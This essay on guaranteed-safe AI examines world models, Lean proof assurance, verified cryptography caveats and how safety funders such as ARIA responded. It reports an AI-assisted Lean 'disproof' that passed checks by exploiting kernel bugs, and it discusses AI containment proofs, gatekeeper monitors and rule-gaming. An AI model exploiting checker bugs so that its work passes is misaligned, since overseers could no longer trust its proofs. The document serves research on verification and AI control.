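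A simulator can be good enough for these purposes without providing a statement that a verifier could prove. Suppose a neural network learns to simulate the tank from a dry summer's readings and then predicts 10,000 test hours correctly. If future hours are like the test hours, its error rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. That still allows two or three errors a year, and nobody knows when they will occur or how large they will be. The estimate also doesn't cover autumn, when conditions will differ from those in the training data.

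Using the simulator to choose actions makes its errors a bigger problem. A controller that compares thousands of plans will pick the one with the best predicted result, and that plan may look best only because the simulator is wrong about it.

Generative models also usually lack explicit variables. A video model can show a tank that looks half full without any number that represents the water level, so the x in the rule x ≤ 10 has nothing to refer to. Even if engineers could identify such a number, they would still have to bound the behaviour of a network far larger than the small transformers that the VNN-COMP tools had great difficulty verifying. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, an opaque simulator is only one level above no model at all.

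Such a simulator could still help engineers find mistakes. They could run a verified controller in it and look for floods. If one run showed rain getting into the tank, they could check whether the real tank had a lid, without having to trust the simulator. A plausible flood could therefore reveal something missing from the model used in the proof, though even a thousand runs without a flood would not prove the controller safe.

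Simulation can also suggest useful simplifications. A Google DeepMind robot learned table tennis entirely in a simulator that its developers had fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs approximated it well enough. Nobody has proved a bound on the error, but people can read and test a model made of springs.

General language models may be more useful for this work than generative world models, because they can write an explicit model as a program that experts can read and correct. Companies will keep improving AI that writes code, which may well make world models much easier to draft. This supports premise 4 to some extent. But even with a better coding model, someone still has to measure the real system and check that the draft leaves nothing important out.

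### Engineering models that industry buys

Industry already pays for explicit models where failures are costly to the buyer. Chip designers have the easiest task. Their models are accurate largely because manufacturers build circuits to behave like their logical descriptions, with safety margins in voltage and timing. Power grid operators calculate the flow through each line and commonly check that the grid would survive the loss of any one line or generator.

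HASH's extended Petri nets came from aviation. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed them at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing. Ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to estimate a probability of one in a billion, but analysts can instead use sampling methods that concentrate on the dangerous cases. The result is an estimate, not a proof, but people can inspect the model's assumptions.

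This market may also cover some of what ARIA funds. Refrigeration failures waste an estimated €4 billion worth of vaccines a year in Europe, so drug companies have good reason to buy better supply-chain models. They have less reason to pay for models of harm to outsiders, so a donor who funded those would be less likely to duplicate commercial work.

### Whether adequate models are possible

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will have adequate models of the most serious AI threats in the near future. If he is right, funding work on such models would be a waste, whether or not companies were also funding it. For example, he thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. But in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single,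 unusually simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Such a simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Society is no easier to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread disinformation, one would need to know who might read it and what they would do with it.

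Dickson also argues that proofs about machines in the physical world would be so valuable that examples should already exist if they were practical, and he knows of none. The argument is strongest for self-driving cars, because their makers bear much of the cost of a crash and have invested heavily in safety, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. It is weaker for DNA synthesis, where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

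Ammann's main reply to Dickson and other critics, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model can be true without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50" is enough for many safety proofs, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any pairing of a viral protein with a human cell-surface protein could let the virus in. Each check requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, this means solving 50,000 small problems instead of running one impossible simulation. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but such mistakes would not endanger anyone.

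This is a good answer to the claim that a safety proof needs a complete simulation, but the smaller problems are still hard. A proof would need reliable limits on how proteins can interact, which a method that only predicts most interactions correctly does not supply. Checking pairs could also miss proteins that let a virus in only when they act together. Ammann acknowledges that the wider plan for protecting against pathogens is beyond current capabilities.

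Ammann and Dickson disagree less about chatbots. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits non-chaotic systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but considers natural language too open for a formal definition of safety. Over-approximation helps little with chatbots. The tank's model can allow users to draw any amount between 0 and 2 and still support a useful proof, but almost no chatbot answer is provably safe if the model allows readers to do anything with it.

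Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans to harm people would have to predict the world well. But such a system would only need to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot read or check.

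Dickson's objection is convincing for society at large and for much of biology, but not for engineered systems with well-understood physics. Some models of harm to outsiders, such as a model of how a water-treatment plant affects people downstream, fall between these cases. They look feasible, but without regulation, companies have limited reason to build them.

### LawZero

The other large non-commercial effort is LawZero, a nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists. That is roughly 3 percent of what AMI Labs raised in a single round. Bengio proposes building Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a safeguard by estimating whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm.

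One way to build such a system is to train a neural network to sample theories T in proportion to their probability given the data D, written P(T | D). People can inspect the theories if they are in a readable form. Suppose the system assigns 95 percent probability to the theory that only the pump adds water to the tank, and 5 percent to the theory that rain gets in too. On a wet night, the rain theory predicts that running the pump will cause an overflow, so the estimated risk is about 5 percent. A gate that permits a risk of at most 1 percent would keep the pump off, even if no engineer had thought of rain.

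This works only if one of the system's theories includes rain. Calculating the exact probabilities usually takes too much computation, so the network must approximate them. More computation should improve the approximation, but unless someone can bound the remaining error, the true risk could be higher than the estimated 5 percent.

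## Assurance: checking that a proof means what it is said to mean

People outside a company have to decide whether to rely on its specification, world model and proof. They include a town that buys a verified controller for its water tank but did not watch anyone write the proof, and the neighbours whose yards would flood, who have never seen the controller. Assurance means giving these outsiders justified confidence that a guarantee applies to the system in use. Premise 4 of the redundancy argument is true for assurance if companies provide this confidence in the course of business, or if this confidence isn't worth paying for.

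An outsider has to establish four things:

- the kernel is sound, so it accepts a theorem only if the theorem follows from the axioms, the statements that a proof assistant takes as true without proof;
- the proof relies on no hidden axioms;
- the theorem says what the summary says;
- the program in the theorem is the program in use.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? They cover everything on the list except the program in use, which doesn't come up in pure mathematics.

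### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that repeatedly halving a number N if it is even, and replacing it with 3N + 1 if it is odd, always leads to 1. Extensive testing had found no exception. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

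The disproof was invalid because of a bug in Lean's kernel, which de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When the kernel processes certain data types that refer to themselves inside other types, it builds a simpler version and checks that. Some arguments dropped out of the simpler version, so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain a meaningless expression. The part of Lean that reads ordinary files would have rejected the expression, but a program can bypass that part and send a definition straight to the kernel.

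Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that can never hold. Because every statement follows from `False`, a kernel with this bug could accept a proof of anything, including the claim that a tank with no controller never overflows. The Lean developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

Nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let through an expression in Kumar's file. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but the file had passed an older version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

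The episode shows that a second kernel protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate attacks. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their errors are unrelated, an honest mistake would get past both about once in a million times. That estimate doesn't apply to someone who deliberately looks for a bug in each kernel and a single proof that exploits both, and AI makes this search much easier. De Moura said of the case that "this is going to keep happening" (quoted by the security site Openwall, 2026).

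Lawrence Paulson was sceptical of the whole approach. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. But two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. However, Lean's release notes describe another soundness bug for which nanoda also accepted the false proof. The developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

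By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command that runs them all. The most important is con-leche. De Moura (2026) describes it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept `False` unless set theory is inconsistent.

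The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular. But con-leche could mislead someone only if it had a bug and the official kernel had another that hid it. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also be faulty. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

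These checks take little computing time. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, although de Moura warns that the current approach will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some people now propose. AI companies also have good reason to help keep Lean sound, because a false proof that Lean accepted would cast doubt on all their published results. Premise 4 therefore looks largely right about the soundness of the kernel.

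### Hidden axioms

Lean's editor shows two blue tick marks beside a finished theorem, but they can mislead. They appear even if the theorem depends on a lemma whose proof is still a `sorry`, because Lean treats the missing proof as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For a complete proof of the tank theorem with no added axioms, it would list at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. If the seller had added an axiom that the level never exceeds 10, the list would include that too.

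Ticks can also appear because of a fault outside the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security company, used GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code and found a fault in the function for cutting up strings of text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows an absurdly short proof with blue ticks beside it.

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends checking them with the tool comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem and its definitions, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and someone else submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and confirms that its statements exactly match those in the challenge file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the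 chosen kernels accept it.

Comparator deals with most of Buzzard's third question, but it is only as sound as the kernels it uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz bug could be exploited even with comparator. Even with several sound kernels, using comparator means assuming that the person who wrote the challenge file made no mistake.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

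On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. A day later it withdrew three, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

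The Lean code that accompanies a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, Buzzard estimates that about 38, or 13 percent, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that the code proved the conjecture.

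For many of the other papers, nobody had worked through all four questions by mid-November. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. Mathematicians hadn't got round to the checks, although the release was famous and anyone could download it.

A human reader has to answer the first question, about the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous because the proof then succeeds.

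Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Axiom's theorem on the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take 56 hours to read at a hundred lines an hour. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one of these groups were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

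A successful proof of a safety theorem is no evidence that its world model is complete, because omissions can make the theorem easier to prove, as leaving rain out of the tank's world model does.

An outsider may lack the hardware even to compile the code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic needed his confirmation, so it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

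*The Footprint Moved* reports a small test of the same questions on the 26 Lean files behind the pages of Artificial Wasteland, a site written by AI. Six kernels accepted every file, but the latest version of Lean could no longer compile two of them, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. In a further group of cases, most of them still uncorrected, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page's claim was about the real thing that the definition stood for. This is weak evidence because the site was checking itself, but it fits with what Buzzard found, since most of the errors were in the prose.

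### The caveats on AWS LibCrypto

A proof about software may also fail to cover the way people use the program. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (Boston, Breese and colleagues) examines AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library. It proves that the library's code for two standard algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, gives the same output as a formal specification. The proofs cover only selected input sizes and do not address side channels, which leak secrets through such things as how long a calculation takes.

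As later proofs covered more of the library, the list of conditions grew. In May 2024, AWS's documentation defined 25 named caveats. The table explains six of them.

| Name of the caveat | What it means |
|---|---|
| MemCorrect | The proofs assume that the functions which reserve and release memory work correctly |
| GcmMultipleOf16 | The proof of AES-GCM covers only whole blocks of 16 bytes |
| GcmADNotVerified | The proof does not cover extra data supplied along with the message |
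| PubKeyValid | The proof does not cover the code that checks whether a public key is valid |
| NoInline | The compiler must not merge certain functions into others |
| ToolGap | Different tools verified neighbouring parts of the code, and the result assumes that they agree |

The theorem does not cover a program that encrypts a 100-byte message in one call, because 100 is not a multiple of 16. The code may well handle the last four bytes correctly, but the proof does not show that it does. A developer can discover this gap only by reading the caveat and knowing how their program calls the library.

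Such caveats tend to disappear as people retell the result inside a client company. Mike Dodds of Galois does not think anyone is being deceptive, since each person is giving a good explanation to someone less technical. Experts also rely on shorthand. Dodds admits not having read the formal model behind the seL4 proofs in detail and guesses that most seL4 users haven't either.

The limits of the proofs were less clear in the case of libcrux, a cryptographic library that Cryspen develops. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs themselves, and included a wrong constant and a false proof about how the code stores data.

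Kobeissi works for the security company Symbolic Software, whose *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that promised "the highest level of assurance" for libcrux. Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of the library was verified yet, that the documentation for each part described what the proofs covered, and that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also said that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely. Kobeissi's list of four bugs in the verified code comes from a version of the paper revised after this reply.

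Both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute, but they agree that it matters what a proof does and does not cover. Bhargavan recalls that in nine years of use, developers of an older verified library, HACL*, twice found errors in its specifications, and that users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified code around it. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS LibCrypto and libcrux. The two libraries differed in how well their developers documented the scope of the proofs and whether they reran the proofs whenever the code changed.

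### The program in use

A customer with a copy of the program can check fairly easily that it is the one the theorem is about. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the proof is about compiled code, as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's are, the developer can publish the hash of that code and the customer can compare it with the hash of the installed program.

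This doesn't work if the program runs on someone else's computers. Suppose an AI company announces a proof that its agents cannot leave their sandbox. Outsiders can download the proof, but they can't see which sandbox the company's servers are running, or whether an engineer has turned it off to fix a problem. The company may also have good reasons not to let strangers inspect its security software.

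Ammann counts this among the open problems of ARIA's programme. An outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the right system "and not some other system", sometimes without seeing confidential details. One possible tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Another is confidential computing, in which a processor can issue a signed report identifying the software it is running. Ammann says that both need further work before they can handle proofs and systems of this size. The signed report covers only that processor, so someone would still have to establish that the agents have no other route out.

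### Who pays for checking

Companies already pay for compliance tests when they cannot sell a product without them. Whether they would also pay for proofs depends on what counts as compliance under the rules.

Some established rules do accept formal proofs. Since 2011, a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has let manufacturers use them in place of some tests. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, requires formal methods at its highest level. Cryptographic products for the American government need validation under the FIPS standard, which relies on laboratory tests, but proof can still help indirectly. *Fast, Formal, FIPS* (2026), a talk by AWS engineers at the ICMC conference, described adding verified code for a post-quantum algorithm to a FIPS-validated library.

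The European Union's AI Act creates weaker demand. It requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in AI systems for high-risk uses, and for most of these uses the provider may assess its own compliance. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A provider could include a proof in its evidence, but the Act does not require one. A company that can comply by testing has little reason to pay for a proof, let alone for an outsider to check what the proof means.

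Companies also have little incentive to buy such checks. Suppose a company has announced that its product is formally verified, and an independent expert offers to check the claim for $50,000. If customers already believe the announcement, a favourable result gains the company nothing, while an unfavourable one might lose it a $10 million contract. The check is worth buying only if customers distrust unchecked claims. The people who would benefit most from it, such as the neighbours of the water tank, are often not customers and so have no contract to withhold.

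If the company does hire an auditor, it will prefer one who reads the theorem generously. Bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The auditor of a proof has less room to be lenient about the kernel, since anyone can rerun it. But the auditor must use judgement to decide whether 25 caveats are compatible with the words "formally verified", and an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to decide that they are.

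Insurers have a better incentive to be strict, because they lose money if a guarantee turns out to be weaker than it sounded. But they care only about losses they have to cover. If a policy pays at most $10 million and a failure does $1 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1 percent of the cost. Insurers also need records of past claims to judge how much a proof reduces the risk, and few such records exist for new kinds of AI failure.

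Mathematicians have so far relied largely on volunteers for this checking. Volunteers came forward quickly for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it was famous and open to everyone. An access-control proof at an AI company's data centre would attract far fewer, even if the company published it.

### Whether law could create the market

Since compliance rules already make companies pay for tests, laws could presumably make them pay for assurance too. The work could be divided as Comparator allows, with a regulator, or an expert it appoints, writing the challenge file that contains the theorem and its definitions, and the developer supplying the proof. The developer could use any prover, even one whose workings are secret, but would have no say in what counts as safe. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, the seller often writes the security claims that evaluators test its product against.

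Besides requiring developers to submit proofs, such a law would need to give assessors the right to inspect the system in use and to return after each update. A levy on the whole industry should fund the assessors' fees, and the regulator should assign them so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. The law would also need to penalize public claims that go beyond the theorem, which would give companies a reason to keep the caveats when they describe the result.

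The main objection is that regulators may not be able to write good challenge files. Few people can both read thousands of lines of Lean and understand data-centre security, and AI companies can pay them more than a government can. A bad rule could be worse than none. If the law required only "a formal proof of safety", the tank's seller could comply by submitting a theorem that the pump setting is always 0 or 3. Every kernel would accept the proof, but the yard could still flood.

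Someone would therefore have to write and test the challenge files before a legislature could sensibly require them. Few customers would pay for that work until the law existed. A sandbox developer might pay for part of it to help sell its product to cautious clients, but it would prefer definitions that the product already meets.

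## What safety-motivated funders did once companies were paying for proof

If customers won't pay for challenge files before a law requires them, the money has to come from governments, charities or investors who care about safety. Some of these funders have already decided what to fund now that companies pay for proof, and their decisions are indirect evidence on the redundancy argument. The clearest case is ARIA, which cancelled an £18 million award because it expected AI companies to produce the same capabilities anyway.

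### ARIA's original plan

ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In its June 2025 call for proposals, ARIA described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI. The AI would design narrower systems, such as a controller for a power grid, rather than deal with the public itself. Each system would come with a mathematical guarantee of safety for its intended use. According to Ammann, who later became director, a successful demonstration was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind.

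The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The £18 million, about 30 percent of the budget, was for machine learning, and ARIA wanted to give all of it to a single non-profit. ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and universities as hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. An AI company could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit with its own board. The winner also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

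The call already asked applicants how much their work would add beyond general AI progress. They had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do, then predict how much the results would improve over two years, allowing for both their own work and better general models. Suppose existing tools solve 20 percent of a set of test problems, and a team expects to reach 90 percent. If general models would reach 85 percent by the same date without the team, the award accounts for 5 of the 70 percentage points gained.

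### Why ARIA cancelled the award

ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and the winner was due to hear in November, but ARIA stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. A team devoted to machine learning therefore seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities it would develop were likely to "come online soon by default".

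Dalrymple had already thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, but had not realised it could simply stop. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping, and the chief executive agreed.

The forecast was right about proof search, and the redundancy argument was correct for this award. Within a year, a general-purpose model running in a simple loop with Lean had solved open Erdős problems, and two AI laboratories had published proofs about widely used compiled code. A new non-profit with £18 million to spend over two years would have had to compete with them and with Harmonic, which raised $120 million in the month ARIA announced its decision.

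However, the money was also supposed to pay for a new non-profit with an independent board and strong security. Faster AI progress does not create such an organisation, and the revised programme does not include one. ARIA had planned for the non-profit to maintain the programme's software from September 2027, and Ammann now lists maintenance among the questions the programme still has to answer. A donor who cancels a project because companies will supply its main product may need to check what else the project would have supplied.

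### Where the £18 million went

With the new thesis of May 2026, ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools. Its earlier call for software infrastructure and human interfaces had offered £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so this was a large increase. By the time Ammann published the thesis, ARIA had committed all the money for tools.

Some of the tools are meant to help engineers turn an informal aim into a formal specification, help the people affected work out what they want, and help auditors find hidden assumptions. Ammann's reason is that as proof search improves, trust comes to rest on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people most need to understand these. On this view, better proof search makes work on specifications more valuable. The programme also studies how groups with different interests could agree on an acceptable level of risk,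 research that companies are unlikely to fund.

Other tools are for AI agents. Today's proof assistants store proofs as text files, which becomes awkward when many agents work on one large model. ARIA wants a database that accepts a change only if the required proofs still hold.

The water tank shows why this could help. Suppose the controller runs the pump when x ≤ 7, and the world model says that users draw between 1 and 2 units an hour. One agent raises the threshold to 8, which is safe because the level can reach at most 8 + 3 − 1 = 10. Another agent corrects the world model to allow for hours when nobody draws water, which is safe with the old threshold because 7 + 3 − 0 = 10. But with both changes, the level can reach 8 + 3 − 0 = 11. Software that merges text files would accept both changes if they were on different lines. ARIA's database should reject the combination and report that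 it breaks the rule x ≤ 10.

Companies may well build this second group of tools themselves. Axiom already manages formal libraries of more than 10 million lines, and libraries that size need fast checking and safe merging. ARIA therefore only partly shifted its money from work that companies fund to work that they neglect. The elicitation and auditing tools are less likely than the database to duplicate commercial work, although an open database would still help researchers who could not get access to a company's own.

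### The turn to cybersecurity

Ammann gives a second reason for the new plan, unrelated to companies paying for proof. The gatekeeper plan depended on governments agreeing to it, and timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA had also assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI systems off the open market, but it says the pace of AI progress disproved this. The programme therefore turned from controlling how developers deploy powerful AI to making society more resilient to it. ARIA might have made this change even if Harmonic and Axiom had never existed, so it is not evidence of redundancy.

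The change affected the applications part of the programme most. Nine research teams had begun work on it in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Possible uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In a second phase, ARIA had intended to choose two to four areas in July 2026 and have working products or pilots by the end of 2027. It dropped that phase and put its applications money into cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish.

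Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids and water systems used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where an attacker may be able to reach them. A small verified program at each end of the connection could reject every message that did not come from the right sender in the right form. In the water tank example, this would stop a stranger from switching on the pump but would not protect the tank against rain.

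ARIA argues that software of this kind is unusually suitable for proof because an attacker can only send it bits, and engineers can in principle describe everything the software might do in response. It cites DARPA's HACMS programme, which built verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break the software. ARIA concedes that many real attacks use phishing, supply-chain tampering or badly configured systems, which such proofs do not address. It estimates that attacks on software alone account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

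ARIA's call for proposals, issued in May 2026, offered £20 million. Teams work in eight-week cycles: they build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent "red team" tries to break it for a week, and they spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the red team because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may leave out real attacks. Companies have little incentive to buy such checks, so this part of the call overlaps less with commercial work than some others do.

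The short cycles also help the team avoid redundant work. If it committed to one target for two years, commercial AI might become able to verify that target in an afternoon before the team finished. With eight-week cycles, the team can move on to a harder target.

ARIA also expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or about £1.6 million over eight cycles, roughly half of a typical £3 million award. Much of this presumably pays for commercial AI models, so ARIA is buying proof search from companies instead of developing its own. That makes sense if proof complements the work ARIA wants done.

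By early December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA said it was still accepting proposals from more teams.

The move to cybersecurity brought ARIA closer to what companies were doing. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries came five months after the call, and Google DeepMind's work on Signal followed in November. Another verified cryptographic library would now be a poor use of ARIA's money. Containing AI agents is a better target, because none of the commercial proofs shows that one program is isolated from another. The physical systems that ARIA gave up were further from the commercial work, but they were also harder to prove things about, because the proofs need good world models.

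### How much weight ARIA's decision can bear

ARIA's decision to cancel is fairly credible evidence that safety money for general proof search had become redundant. Dalrymple had designed the programme and had reason to defend it, but concluded that companies would soon overtake a central part of it. The decision to expand the tools is weaker evidence that they were the best alternative, because the people who made it were already running the tools programme and were not comparing it with every other way of spending £18 million on safety.

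One funder's decision is also weak evidence of whether the new plan will work. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA expects the most important uses of its tools to come later, from other people. ARIA also has to assume that AI systems will be reliable enough to help draft models and specifications, because no kernel can check whether these are complete.

### Safety money in startups

Some investors who care about AI safety have funded companies that sell proof. On 29 October 2026 the startup &Truth announced that it had raised $70 million in its first funding round, nearly as much as the whole budget of ARIA's programme. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that the money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital, whom the company did not name. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors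 must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns.

&Truth's product will check code in several programming languages against formal requirements and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect. The company builds on Lean and on CSLib, the Lean library that Atlas Computing has also supported, and plans to release its own basic libraries as open source. It estimates that AI makes verification at least 100 times faster and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Together, these speedups would cut a year of round-the-clock work to less than an hour. The announcement included no benchmarks for these estimates.

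Sequent, a London startup, is much smaller. It raised $2.2 million in a round co-led by Frachtis, an investment firm, and Metaplanet, which belongs to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long supported AI safety. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) traces the company to a flaw that its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced in 2021 into the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to steal more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove the compiler correct and is now Sequent's chief technology officer.

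Engineers using Sequent's product, Alan, write a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance. AI searches for a proof, and HOL4, an older proof assistant, checks it. Curve was the first paying customer. For one type of Curve's pools, which combine depositors' money, Alan proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set amount from the depositors.

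A safety-motivated investor might hope that companies like these will attract private money to work that would otherwise depend on grants. Suppose the investor puts in $1 million, which persuades ordinary investors to add $9 million. If the company spends 10 percent of the total on safety work that no customer would buy, the investor has obtained $1 million worth of that work, the same as from a grant. If it spends 2 percent, the amount falls to $200,000. The result is worse if the ordinary investors would have invested anyway, because then the safety-motivated investor has attracted no extra money. But an investor may get the money back and use it again, which a grantmaker cannot do.

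So far, the companies seem to be responding to customer demand more than drawing investors towards neglected work. Sequent's first customer is in blockchain, a sector that already buys proofs. &Truth's description of its product would suit almost any software company. Neither product includes a world model, and neither company has announced a specification for how an AI system should treat third parties.

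The tools could still be useful for safety. A product that proves withdrawals stay within a limit might also prove that an AI agent can open only the network connections on an approved list. Kumar's DeepMind research on how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its point is relevant to checking such a specification. But someone would have to supply the rule and pay for the work. A safety investor could make this more likely by asking the company to devote a fixed share of its effort to specifications with no commercial buyer. Without such a condition, the investment mostly funds more proofs for commercial customers.

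### Whether to wait for cheaper proof

Even if companies will never fund some safety work, that work may be cheaper to do later. Proof costs have fallen so much since 2025 that a donor who had waited a year could have bought far more proof for the same money.

The reply is that proof is only the last step. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann expects AI to make proof search much faster but says that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Ammann compares the task to the year 2000 problem, when programmers had to correct software that stored years as two digits. Thousands of teams did this in time to prevent a disaster, but they knew the deadline, and nobody knows when AI-assisted attacks will become most dangerous.

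Suppose a specification for a water company's control system takes three years, because engineers, regulators and residents have to agree on it. A proof would take two years with today's tools but a month with the tools available three years from now. If work on the specification starts now, the guarantee is ready in three years and one month. If everyone waits three years for the faster tools before starting, the guarantee is ready in six years and one month. Paying for better proof search today would bring either date forward by at most a month.

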